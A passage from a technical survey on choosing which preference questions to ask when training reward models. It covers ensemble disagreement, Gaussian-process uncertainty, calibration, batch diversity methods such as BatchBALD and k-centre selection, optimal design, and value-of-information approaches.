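The best-known rule of this kind, from Christiano and colleagues, uses disagreement:

1. The learner draws ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it will ask about.
2. Three reward models each predict which clip in every pair the person will prefer.
3. The learner computes the variance of the three predictions, which is the square of their standard deviation.
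4. It sends the pairs with the highest variance to the person.

The three models must differ for this to work. Each one trains on its own random sample of the answers, as large as the full set but drawn with replacement, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. This is called *bootstrapping*. In a large set, each sample misses about 37% of the answers. The experimenters also held back about 37% of the data from each model to check that it wasn't just memorising its answers. The agent trained on the average of the three models' normalised rewards.

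Three models give only a rough estimate of variance. If all the candidate pairs were equally uncertain and the predictions for each pair followed a bell curve, the top tenth would still have an estimated variance at least 2.3 times the average, purely by chance. This rule therefore selects some pairs by luck, which makes it more like random selection than it seems.

Christiano and colleagues called the rule "a crude approximation", and it made performance worse on some of their tasks. They would have preferred to rank questions by how much each answer could be expected to help the agent, but left that to future work.

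### Its origin in robot grasping

Christiano and colleagues describe their rule as similar to one in *Active Reward Learning* (2014), in which Daniel, Viering and colleagues taught a robot hand to pick up a box filled with metal bars. The robot had no camera. A person rated some of its grasps from −1,000 to 1,000, and a reward model learned to predict these ratings from the forces on the fingertips. The researchers preferred ratings to comparisons because a comparison carries at most one bit, whereas psychological experiments suggested that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits about a stimulus that varies along one dimension.

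The reward model was a *Gaussian process*, which predicts a value for each new case by comparing it with known cases, and also computes how uncertain that prediction is. For a grasp with fingertip forces $o$, the variance is

$$\sigma^2(o) = k(o,o) - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

Here $k(o,o)$ is the variance before the person has rated anything. Earlier ratings reduce this variance by the second term, which is larger when the rated grasps are similar to the new one. The vector $\mathbf{k}$ holds the similarities between the new grasp and the rated ones, and the matrix $K$ holds the similarities among the rated grasps, plus the noise in the ratings.

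The robot did not simply ask about the grasp with the highest variance. After each round of attempts, it nominated the grasp that seemed most likely to beat the best one rated so far. If that grasp had no rating yet, the robot asked about it only if

$$\frac{\sigma(o)}{\sqrt{\beta}} > \lambda$$

where $\beta$ is the estimated variance of the noise in the person's ratings and $\lambda$ is a threshold. This compares missing knowledge with noise directly. Suppose that the initial variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the person has rated one grasp. For a new grasp with exactly the same forces, $\sigma$ is 0.30 and the ratio is 0.95. For one whose similarity to the rated grasp is 0.61, $\sigma$ is 0.82 and the ratio is 2.6. With a threshold of 1.3, the robot would ask about the second grasp but not the first.

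Daniel and colleagues ran three trials of 150 grasps each, and the robot learned to grasp the box in all of them. It asked 6 questions in the first trial and 12 in the second. In the third, a thumb joint broke partway through, and the robot had to find a new way to hold the box. The new grip produced unfamiliar forces, so the robot began asking more questions, reaching a total of 27, although no one had told it about the broken thumb.

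However, the threshold needs tuning. In a simulated reaching task, raising it from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of questions and moderately reduced performance, but changing it tenfold prevented the robot from learning the task.

The 2017 rule still selected uncertain cases but dropped the threshold. It ranks the candidates and sends a scheduled number of them to the person, even if the models' predictions barely differ on any of them. It also doesn't account for whether a clip shows promising behaviour. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues introduced a score called expected policy divergence in their follow-up paper, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (2015), and tested it on a robot that had to swing up a pendulum.

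### Estimating uncertainty in a neural network

Gaussian processes become impractical with many answers, because computation grows with the cube of the number of answers, so ten times as many take about 1,000 times as much. Gaussian processes also scale poorly to inputs with many dimensions, such as video or text. Neural networks can handle such inputs. A standard network gives only a prediction, but researchers have several ways to add a measure of how far to trust it.

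**Ensembles** are the most common method. Christiano and colleagues used three networks and Clarke used five, each with different random starting weights. Training and running five networks takes about five times the computation of one. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, call this prohibitive for large language models. One version that needs less computation trains several small networks, or "heads", on top of one shared language model. Another trains several *low-rank adapters*, small sets of additional weights that adjust the shared model's layers.

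Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward, so one model in an ensemble may give every clip 5 points more than another. The two would then seem to disagree strongly about the reward of each clip, although they predict the same answers. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty during training that keeps every model's rewards centred on zero. The 2017 rule avoids the problem by measuring disagreement about comparisons, where the extra points cancel out.

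**Dropout** switches off a random part of the network each time it makes a prediction, so repeating the prediction gives a spread of answers from a single trained network. This moves the extra computation from training to prediction, since the learner must run the network several times for each clip. Applying dropout only just before the last layer avoids most of that computation, because the earlier layers then need to run only once per clip.

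**The Laplace approximation** also uses a single network. After training, it measures the curvature of the penalty, which is how sharply the penalty rises as the weights move away from their best values. It then describes the plausible weights with a bell curve centred on the best ones. The spread of the bell curve is the inverse of the curvature, so it is narrow where a small change in the weights makes the fit much worse, and wide where many other weights would explain the answers almost equally well.

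Suppose a model has only one weight, and the curvature before any answers is 1, so the weight's standard deviation is also 1. Comparing two clips that differ by one unit in the weight's feature adds at most 0.25 to the curvature. Twelve comparisons that each add 0.25 raise the curvature to 4 and halve the standard deviation, but halving it again takes another 48. Comparing clips with the same value of that feature adds nothing.

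The method needs a table of curvatures with one entry for every pair of weights in the network, which is about 5 quadrillion entries for a language model with 70 million weights. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) therefore applies the method only to the last layer of its reward model, which has about 512 weights and needs about 262,000 entries. The paper combines the uncertainty score with another that favours comparisons between strong candidates. In 38 runs on a simple mathematical optimization problem, an equal mix of the two scores needed fewer comparisons than either alone.

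**Epistemic networks** take a random number as an extra input. Training encourages the network to make the same prediction for every value of this number where it has data, but lets its predictions vary elsewhere. The learner tries several values and measures the spread of the predictions. A small network added to a larger one can do this, so it takes much less compute than a full ensemble.

The methods that need less compute share a weakness when they leave most of the network fixed. Suppose that a language model's fixed layers represent a signed contract and a scrap of paper identically. Every head will then give them the same reward, whatever its weights, and predict that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. Because the heads all agree, there will be no reason to ask about the pair. Methods that vary the whole network could reveal the difference, but they need more compute.

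### Why early estimates are poor

All these methods work worst at the beginning, when a good choice of questions would save the most. After only a few answers, the spread of an ensemble's predictions still depends heavily on the networks' random starting weights and design. Clarke warns that these early estimates may be biased in a way that random selection is not. Clarke also cites an image-classification experiment in which BALD did no better than random selection before the fiftieth example.

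Bootstrapping adds some noise. Suppose the person has answered only one question about a broken cup. Since each bootstrap sample misses about 37% of the answers, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of three models has not trained on that answer. The models may then keep disagreeing about broken cups, and the learner may ask again. There is also about a 5% chance that none of the three has trained on it, in which case the learner has learned nothing from the answer. Drawing new samples each time the models retrain would reduce both problems.

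Clarke notes that the 2017 system kept training the same models as new answers came in. The models had therefore trained longer on early answers than on recent ones, and their uncertainty about recently judged clips could remain too high. The usual remedy in active learning is to retrain from scratch after each new batch of answers, which takes more computation.

Clarke also tested whether the estimates could at least be used to detect repeated questions. When copies of one pair made up half of the candidate pool, learning with BALD did not suffer significantly, while random selection did worse. This is a fairly easy test, because an exact copy is the clearest case of a question whose answer is already known.

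### Are the estimates calibrated?

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things happen: when it gives an answer a probability of 80%, that answer should turn out to be right about 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the predictions into $K$ groups by their probability and compute the *expected calibration error*:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{K} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,f_m - \bar p_m\,\bigr|$$

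Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in group $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, $\bar p_m$ is the group's average prediction, and $f_m$ is how often the predicted answer matched the actual one.

*RewardUQ* compares four methods for language models: an ensemble of heads, an ensemble of low-rank adapters, dropout, and a Laplace approximation of the last layer. The experimenters trained them on sets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on a standard benchmark. All four methods had a calibration error below 0.1 in the models they examined for calibration. But no method was consistently best at being confident when right and unsure when wrong. The Laplace approximation did best in most settings, though the ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training sets.

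The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when that model had already learned to predict human preferences. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the experimenters attribute to overconfidence.

These results provide little evidence about a learner with a few hundred answers, because the starting models that helped most had already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The experimenters also didn't use the estimates to choose questions, since they wanted to study the estimates separately from their uses.

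A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful for choosing questions. *RewardUQ* counts every comparison twice, once in each order, so each possible answer is right exactly half the time. A model that always predicted 0.5 would have a calibration error of zero, but the learner couldn't use it to rank questions. Choosing well requires uncertainty estimates that are higher for the pairs the model has learned less about, even if their exact values are wrong.

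Pan and colleagues calibrate their reward model differently. The model predicts a range for each reward, and they widen or narrow these ranges until a chosen share, such as 90%, contain the true ratings for examples held back from training. They use the width of each range to give unreliable rewards less influence when training a language model, not to choose questions.

A wide range would be an ambiguous signal for choosing questions. It might mean that the model was trained on few similar replies, or that people rate such replies very differently, which more answers would not change. The 90% guarantee also applies only to replies from the same source as the held-back examples. Training moves the agent's behaviour away from those examples, so the guarantee no longer holds for the new behaviour, where human answers are most needed.

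## Asking questions that differ from one another

An uncertainty score rates each question separately, so two questions can both score highly because of the same gap in the reward model's training. Asking one then makes the other mostly redundant. For example, if several reward models disagree about whether people mind broken cups, they will disagree about every clip in which a cup breaks, and those clips will fill the top of the ranking.

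Retraining after every answer would mostly solve this, because the first answer would lower the scores of the remaining cup questions. But retraining takes time, so many learners send questions in batches. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that batches save a person from waiting for the computation after every question and let several people answer in parallel. They accept that batches take more questions in total. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a set of standard tests for learning from preferences, sent 50 to 200 questions at a time to a simulated teacher on their walking tasks.

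### What a repeated question adds

A learner that takes the questions with the highest mutual information is in effect adding up their separate scores, so it counts shared information twice. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, instead compute how much all the answers in a batch would reveal together:

$$I(y_1,\dots,y_b) = H(y_1,\dots,y_b) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{b} H(p_{ij})$$

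Here $y_j$ is the answer to question $j$, $b$ is the number of questions in the batch, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to clip A in question $j$. As with a single question, the score is entropy minus noise, but the entropy is now that of the whole set of answers.

Suppose the learner has chosen a question to which three models give probabilities of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05. It can add either an exact copy of that question or a different one.

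| Second question | Predicted probability of A | Score alone (bits) | Both questions together (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Different question | 0.85, 0.15, 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.83 |

Ranking the questions by their individual scores would select the copy, which scores higher than the different question. But the copy adds only 0.25 bits to the first question's 0.48, because its answer mostly repeats what the first answer revealed. The different question adds its full 0.35 bits, because it distinguishes the second model from the other two.

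BatchBALD builds the batch one question at a time, always adding the question that raises the total most. Kirsch and colleagues prove that this achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible total. The total gets harder to compute as the batch grows, because each extra comparison doubles the number of possible sets of answers, from 1,024 for ten comparisons to about a quadrillion for fifty. Kirsch and colleagues therefore estimate the entropy of larger batches from random samples. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) offers an approximation that takes less computation.

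The evidence for BatchBALD comes from labelling images. Kirsch and colleagues built a dataset with three slightly noisy copies of every image in a collection of handwritten digits, and requested labels ten at a time. Ranking by BALD did worse than choosing at random, while BatchBALD still did well. On the original collection, a typical run needed 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy with BatchBALD and 250 with BALD. BatchBALD in batches of ten also did almost as well as BALD with retraining after every label, so it avoided most of the accuracy loss from batching.

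In Clarke's experiment on reward learning, copies did not significantly harm BALD, but they were all copies of a single pair. They could probably spoil only a batch or so, because the pair's score would fall once the model had trained on an answer. Kirsch and colleagues copied every image, so copies could spoil any batch.

### Covering the candidate pool

A learner can also spread its questions without using any predictions. It needs only a distance $d$ between candidates, and it looks for a set of $b$ questions that leaves no candidate far from the nearest chosen one. This is the *k-centre* problem:

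$$\min_{|S| \le b}\; \max_{i}\; \min_{j \in S}\; d(x_i, x_j)$$

The usual method is greedy:

1. Start with one candidate, or with the questions the person has already answered.
2. Measure how far each remaining candidate is from the nearest chosen question.
3. Choose the candidate for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch is full.

Suppose that five candidates lie along a line and the learner may ask three of them.

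| Position | Disagreement | Distance from 0 | Distance from the nearer of 0 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | chosen | chosen |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 9 | chosen |

Ranking by disagreement picks 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which are practically the same question. Greedy k-centre selection, started at 0, picks 9 and then 5. Its three questions have a total disagreement of 0.95 instead of 1.17, about a fifth less, but they cover three kinds of behaviour instead of one.

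The best possible choice is 0.1, 5 and 9, which leaves every candidate within 0.1 of a question. The greedy choice leaves the candidate at 0.2 twice that far from its nearest question. With the greedy method, the largest distance from a candidate to its nearest question is never more than twice what the best choice would give.

K-centre selection tends to pick outliers. If the candidate at position 9 is a recording from a faulty sensor, the method still adds it first. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), which applies k-centre selection to images, therefore includes a version that is allowed to leave a limited number of points uncovered. This remedy is risky in reward learning, because the clip least like the others may show a rare accident rather than a fault.

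### Combining uncertainty with coverage

K-centre selection could use the whole budget on questions whose answers the reward model can already predict. Lee and colleagues define mixed schemes that guard against this. The learner draws a random pool of pairs, shortlists those with the highest ensemble disagreement or entropy, and applies k-centre selection to the shortlist.

The length of the shortlist controls the balance between disagreement and coverage. In the example above, a shortlist of four drops the candidate at 9. Starting at 0, the learner then picks 5 and 0.2, so it still asks about one near-copy. A shortlist of three would give the same result as ranking by disagreement, and a shortlist of five would give the same result as choosing by coverage alone.

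*Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) argues that settings like this one need tuning for each dataset, which is impossible when the learner collects its data only once. Another simple scheme adds random noise to the scores before ranking them. Its inventors found that one amount of noise worked well everywhere, but the 2025 paper's experiments led to a different conclusion.

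Bıyık and Sadigh use a shortlist too. They assume that the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. What matters in a comparison is then the difference between the two trajectories' features:

$$\psi = \phi(\xi_A) - \phi(\xi_B)$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of trajectory $\xi$. From 500,000 sampled pairs, the learner keeps the 200 most informative and reduces them to a batch of ten. One method groups the 200 values of $\psi$ into ten clusters and asks about the most central pair in each. Another, *successive elimination*, finds the two pairs closest to each other, discards the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain. On the five candidates above, with disagreement as the measure of information, it discards 0.1 and 0.2 and keeps 0, 5 and 9.

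Successive elimination always keeps the most informative question, because it discards a question only in favour of a more informative one. Bıyık and Sadigh use this to prove that asking questions in batches of ten requires at most ten times as many questions as asking one at a time for the same guarantee. The proof assumes that the other nine questions in each batch provide no information. It also holds for picking the ten most informative questions without regard to diversity, so it gives no reason to prefer diverse batches.

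A later paper, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik and Sadigh, 2024), introduced a method that uses a *determinantal point process*, which scores a whole set of questions by the determinant of a matrix. The matrix combines how informative each question is with how similar the questions are to one another. For example, two questions that each score 1 alone and have similarity $s$ score $1 - s^2$ together. If their similarity is 0.1, the score is 0.99, but if their similarity is 0.99, the score is only about 0.02.

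### Optimal design

Determinants are also central to *optimal design*, a branch of statistics that plans experiments so that they reveal as much as possible. Applied to comparisons, it keeps a running record of which feature differences the learner has already asked about. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the contribution of one comparison as $p(1-p)\,\psi\psi^\top$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers clip A. The learner adds these contributions up in a matrix $V$ and asks the question that would increase its determinant most:

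$$\det\bigl(V + p(1-p)\,\psi\psi^\top\bigr) = \det(V)\,\bigl(1 + p(1-p)\,\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi\bigr)$$

Choosing the set of questions that maximizes the determinant of the information matrix is called *D-optimal design*. This matrix is the same table of curvatures that the Laplace approximation uses, and a larger determinant means that fewer combinations of weights remain plausible.

For example, a robot's reward might depend on its speed and its distance from people. The diagonal of $V$ starts with a 1 for each feature. The person has answered twelve questions about clips that differed by one unit of speed, and preferred the faster clip in six of them. The model therefore predicts $p = 0.5$, and each question has added 0.25 to the speed entry. The diagonal entries are now 4 for speed and 1 for distance, so the determinant of $V$ is 4.

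| Next question | Feature difference $\psi$ | New determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Speed again | (1, 0) | 4.25 |
| A mixture | (0.7, 0.7) | 4.61 |
| Distance from people | (0, 1) | 5.00 |

The learner asks about distance. The plausible weights form an ellipse whose area is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det V}$, so this question shrinks the area by about 11%, whereas another question about speed would shrink it by 3%.

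The learner can add a question to $V$ before the person has answered it, so the method suits batches. A second question about distance would multiply the determinant by 1.20 instead of 1.25, and its advantage over a question about speed keeps shrinking until the learner has asked about both equally. Optimal design also treats "A or B?" and "B or A?" as identical, because $\psi\psi^\top$ is the same when $\psi$ changes sign. Lee and colleagues measure how far apart two questions are by joining the states of both clips in each question into one long list, which places "A or B?" far from "B or A?", although they expected such swaps to be too rare to matter.

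With a neural network, the features usually come from its last layer, and the formula is only an approximation. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good this approximation is for deep reward models.

### Questions that are already settled

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that optimal design has the wrong goal. Its goal is to measure the reward precisely everywhere, but a learner that only has to predict which of two replies people prefer can stop once it knows the sign of the difference in reward.

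Their greedy rule uses a confidence interval for the difference in reward between the two replies. If the estimated difference is $\hat\Delta$ and the interval extends a distance $D$ on either side, the rule asks the question with the largest value of

$$D - |\hat\Delta|$$

This is how much the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. In the invented example below, three rules each choose a different pair.

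| Pair | Estimated difference | $D$ | $D - \lvert\hat\Delta\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A rule based on the widest interval picks pair 1, although people almost certainly prefer the first reply. A rule based on predictions near 50% picks pair 3, although the model already has a good deal of information about it. The greedy rule picks pair 2.

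Zhao and Jun show how many questions this can save in a simple case with $d$ features, where each question tests one feature. One feature has a small weight $\varepsilon$ and the others have weight 1. A rule based on width tests every feature roughly equally often, so it takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ questions to settle the feature with the small weight. The greedy rule stops testing the easy features early and takes on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 200 questions instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

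Their main guarantee concerns a second, more complicated algorithm. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, it predicts the preferred reply correctly for every pair in the pool. The number of questions depends on how hard the particular pool is, through the quantity

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\max_{z}\frac{z^\top H_\lambda^{-1} z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}$$

Here $z$ holds the features of a pair, $\theta^*$ the true weights, and $\lambda$ the share of questions about each pair. $H_\lambda$ is the information those questions provide. The fraction is large when a pair's reward difference is both uncertain and small, and $\rho^*$ is its value for the hardest pair under the best possible allocation. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method with the same reliability. Ignoring logarithms and a fixed constant, the leading term of their result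 is within a factor of about 1.2 of this bound if no true preference is stronger than 88%, but the factor rises to about 19 if some reach 99.3%.

The guarantee assumes that a weighted sum of fixed features describes people's preferences exactly and that there are no ties. It also requires far too many questions to be practical. For 100 pairs with 15 features and 95% confidence, the formula for the opening phase alone gives about 5 million. At the end, the algorithm must repeat every question from its main phase, because the proof requires answers that did not influence the choice of questions, but a person who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which would defeat the purpose of asking again.

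Zhao and Jun used simpler versions in their experiments. They tested the greedy rule on existing human judgments of chatbot replies, selecting 50 pairs at a time, and its selections led to better predictions of preferences than those of five other rules, including random choice. D-optimal design did well early and then stopped improving, which they attribute to the fact that it doesn't use the answers. Choosing the pairs with predictions nearest 50% started slowly and eventually caught up.

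Zhao and Jun tested the second algorithm on 100 artificial pairs, with 75 opening questions instead of millions. Forty of the pairs were nearly even and differed along the same direction. The rule that selects pairs with even predictions concentrated on those forty and left many easy pairs unsettled. Retraining more often would not have fixed this, because nearly even pairs stay nearly even no matter how many answers the learner collects. However, Zhao and Jun designed the pool to contain such a cluster, and they scored each method by how many intervals excluded zero, which is what their own algorithm is designed to achieve.

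### Making the candidates themselves diverse

No selection rule can pick varied clips from a pool that lacks them. An untrained agent that moves at random generates clips that look much alike. The agent that Lee and colleagues tested therefore explores before anyone answers a question, earning rewards for reaching novel states.

de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz (2024), in *EnQuery*, address a different lack of variety. Their robot drives to a goal past a person and several obstacles. Its policy always takes the same route in the same scene, so a learner that wants two different clips has to take them from different scenes. The person then has to compare driving styles while the surroundings differ too.

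EnQuery trains four policies at once, with an added term that rewards them for choosing different actions. The term weakens as the robot approaches the goal, so that all four still arrive. The learner then shows the person two routes with the same start, goal and obstacles. This creates variety within each question, whereas k-centre selection creates it between questions.

A simulated teacher always preferred the route that stayed farther from the person. After 15 questions, the robot trained with EnQuery kept an average minimum distance of 3.2 metres, compared with 2.5 metres for a robot trained on random clips from different scenes and 1.2 metres for one with no such training. After 60 questions, the distance was 2.1 metres with EnQuery and 2.7 metres with random clips. The reward models showed a similar pattern, with random clips giving better predictions from 18 questions onwards. EnQuery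 compared whole routes, while the random clips lasted about four seconds, so some of EnQuery's early advantage may come from using longer clips.

Variety also lowered the success rate. The four policies reached the goal in 91% of attempts, compared with 94% for a single policy, and the rate fell rapidly once de Heuvel and colleagues strengthened the term by more than about 12%. They expect people to answer more consistently when only the robot's behaviour differs, but have not yet tested this with people.

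### Different in what respect?

Every method for asking varied questions depends on the features it uses to compare events. Turning on the office lights changes every pixel in a robot's camera image, while replacing a scrap of paper with a signed contract changes only a few. A learner that measured difference in pixels would ask about the lighting and treat the contract as nearly identical to the scrap.

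One option is to measure distance in the reward model's own features, which training adapts to what people care about. But like uncertainty estimates, these features are close to random at first and may not distinguish the contract from the scrap. De Heuvel and colleagues mention a learner that measures distance between compressed descriptions of the trajectories, which a network can learn to produce without human answers. This avoids relying on near-random features early on, but a description can accurately capture how trajectories vary and still omit the detail that matters to the person.

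Spreading questions out also uses some of them on behaviour that no good agent would show. A walking robot can fall in far more ways than it can walk, and k-centre selection doesn't account for which of these behaviours will still occur after training. This may be one reason coverage did no better than random questions when Lee and colleagues tried it on a four-legged robot.

One argument for diversity is that a reward model needs some examples of bad behaviour. If nobody has judged a certain kind of fall, the model may overrate it, and the agent will then learn to fall. One answer about each kind may be enough to prevent this, and selecting for coverage is a good way to get it. A learner can also restrict the pool to recent behaviour before spreading its questions, or train the agent on the basic task first, as EnQuery does, so that most of the routes it compares at least reach the goal.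 These measures reduce the number of wasted questions, but a learner that selects only by distance still gives a strange and useless movement the same priority as an equally strange one that the agent might adopt.

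## Asking what would change the agent's choice

Rules based on uncertainty or coverage aim to make the reward model accurate, but an agent can often behave well without an accurate one. A delivery robot with a good route doesn't need to know exactly how bad a much worse route is. The alternative is to value a question by how much better the agent would do after hearing the answer, which makes a question worth asking only if some possible answer would change what the agent does.

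### The value of one answer

The *value of information* is the expected gain in the agent's performance from hearing the answer before it acts. Write $G(\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$, and $y$ for the answer to question $q$:

$$\text{VOI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\Bigl[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi)\mid y]\Bigr] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi)]$$

The first term is the return the agent expects if it hears the answer and then picks the best policy. The second is the return it expects if it picks now. The difference is never negative, because the agent can ignore the answer.

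Suppose a robot must choose one of three routes, and can first ask a person what one of them is worth.

| Route | Possible values | Expected value | Standard deviation | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 for certain | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 (probability 0.4) or 0 (0.6) | 3.2 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| C | 0 or −10 (0.5 each) | −5 | 5 | 0 |

Without asking, the robot takes route A and gets 5. If it asks about B, it has a 40% chance of hearing "8" and switching, and otherwise it stays with A. Its expected return is $0.4 \times 8 + 0.6 \times 5 = 6.2$, so the question is worth 1.2. Asking about C is worth nothing, because C is worse than A whatever the answer. But C is the most uncertain route by both entropy and standard deviation, so a robot that chose its questions by uncertainty would ask about C first.

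An answer is worth more if the robot can use it repeatedly. Over ten trips, asking about B is worth 12. If asking carries a penalty of 2, the robot should ask only if it will make at least two trips.

Robert Cohn and colleagues called this kind of score *expected myopic gain* in their work on agents that can question a human operator. It is myopic because it is calculated as if the current question were the agent's last.

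### Answers that are only useful together

The assumption matters when people make mistakes. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time about whether B is the good route. A "yes" raises the probability that B is good from 0.4 to 0.73 and its expected value to 5.8, so the robot switches. The question is now worth 0.36 instead of 1.2. If the person is right only 70% of the time, a "yes" raises B's expected value to 4.9. The robot stays with A either way, so the question is worth nothing, even though the answer carries about 0.11 bits of information about B.

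Suppose the robot can ask two such people, whose errors are independent. Two "yes" answers raise B's expected value to 6.3, so the robot switches to B. Together the two questions are worth 0.32, but a robot that calculates only one step ahead will never ask the first, because each question is worth nothing alone.

According to *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), one more observation rarely changes which option looks best. A one-step calculation therefore gives asking a value at or near zero, and the agent stops asking too early.

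Looking further ahead soon becomes impossible. For a choice between $K$ options with rewards of 0 or 1, Krueger and colleagues estimate that an exact calculation must consider around $n^{2K}$ situations, where $n$ is the number of rounds. With six options and 10,000 rounds, that is $10^{48}$ situations.

Even one step takes a lot of computation when the agent has to learn its policy by trial and error, because it would have to retrain for every possible answer to every candidate question. Every practical method therefore approximates the value of information or replaces it with something easier to compute.

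### Comparing a new behaviour with the best so far

One way to simplify the problem is to consider only one kind of question: is this new behaviour better than the best one so far? Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, wanted to train swarms of robots, where people can recognise good behaviour in the swarm but can't write a reward for each robot. After each demonstration, a person ranks it against the previous best. The ideal next demonstration $x$ has the highest *expected utility of selection*, a score from earlier work on recommendation systems. If the person answers without error, it equals

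$$\text{EUS}(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(u(x),\,u(x^*))\bigr]$$

where $u$ is the person's unknown valuation and $x^*$ is the best demonstration so far. If route A is the best so far, B scores 6.2 and C scores 5. Subtracting the 5 that A already provides gives the values in the table above.

The hard part is finding the behaviour with the highest score. A robot's policy may be a neural network with thousands of weights, and a tiny change in them can completely change what the robot does. Akrour and colleagues therefore learn preferences over a description of the behaviour, the share of time the robot spends in each of several clusters of sensor and motor readings. But it is very hard to find weights that produce behaviour matching a given description, so they approximate the score. On two standard test problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and planning a cancer treatment, their method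 learned a competent policy from a couple of dozen rankings.

In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked about much shorter stretches of behaviour. The two clips in each question start from the same state and usually last ten steps. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the policies the person might have in mind, and assumes that the person prefers the clip closer to what that policy would do. Wilson and colleagues tested two ways to choose questions:

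- *Query by disagreement* draws two policies from the distribution and runs both from the same starting state. If their trajectories differ by more than a threshold, the learner asks which is better.
- *Expected belief change* generates a set of such pairs and asks about the one whose answer should shift the distribution most.

In tests on four control problems, including balancing a bicycle, a program answered the questions using a hand-designed target policy. Wilson and colleagues report that active selection could be substantially more efficient than random selection. However, their random questions compared policies drawn from the original distribution, without using earlier answers. Some of the advantage may therefore come from using the answers to propose better policies, rather than from choosing well among the possible questions.

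Neither of their rules estimates how much reward the agent would gain from an answer. If two policies are almost equally good, finding out which one the person has in mind may greatly shift the distribution but barely improve the agent's return.

### Putting a price on each answer

In Krueger and colleagues' *active reinforcement learning*, the agent chooses an action at each step and also chooses whether to see the reward, which incurs a penalty $c$. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, including rewards it doesn't see, minus its total penalties, so it has to work out for itself when to stop asking.

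*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each patient. If two treatments still look almost equal after 200 patients, another evaluation may cost more than it could gain.

When the agent repeatedly chooses between the same options, the best strategy is to ask the person questions for a while and then never ask again. If asking isn't worthwhile now, it won't be next round, when the agent will know no more and have less time to use the answer.

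Comparing two nearly equal options adds more to an agent's loss when it has to ask to see rewards. An ordinary learner sees every reward, so while comparing the options it loses only the small difference between them. An agent that has to ask also loses $c$ for each reward it sees, however close the options are. In the worst case, the total loss over $n$ rounds grows as $n^{2/3}$ instead of $n^{1/2}$. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 460 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

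In tasks with many states, the agent can ask fewer questions by skipping states it can't avoid. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing what that position is worth can't improve any move. The agent can also learn where its actions lead without asking the person, and then ask about the states it can choose whether to visit.

Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of seeing a reward by comparing an agent that knows it with one that does not. The number of times to pay for the reward of action $a$ in state $s$ is then

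$$N(s,a) = \frac{k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}(s,a)}{c}$$

where $E$ is the number of episodes left and $k$ sets how eager the agent is to ask. If knowing a reward would gain 0.05 per episode, 1,000 episodes remain, the price is 10 and $k$ is 1, the agent pays five times.

Krueger and colleagues tested this method on small artificial tasks over 4,096 episodes, with each question deducting 1 or 10 from the agent's total reward. On a Y-shaped path where only the last two states involved a choice, the method did better than rules that asked about every state equally often. On a simple chain with a reward only at the end, it earned more reward before deductions but asked so many questions that it did worse overall. It also asked too little in the early episodes, when answers would have been useful for longest. With the larger deduction, an agent that never asked did remarkably well on the chain,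 probably because its initial beliefs were optimistic. They caution that these results are not a rigorous evaluation.

Another rule looks several questions ahead to avoid stopping too early. It estimates how many answers in a row would bring the second-best option level with the best. The agent asks only if the total penalty for those questions is less than a set multiple of the expected loss from committing now. In tests with penalties of 2 and 50 per question, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but its results depended less on the size of the penalty.

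### Planning which answers to buy

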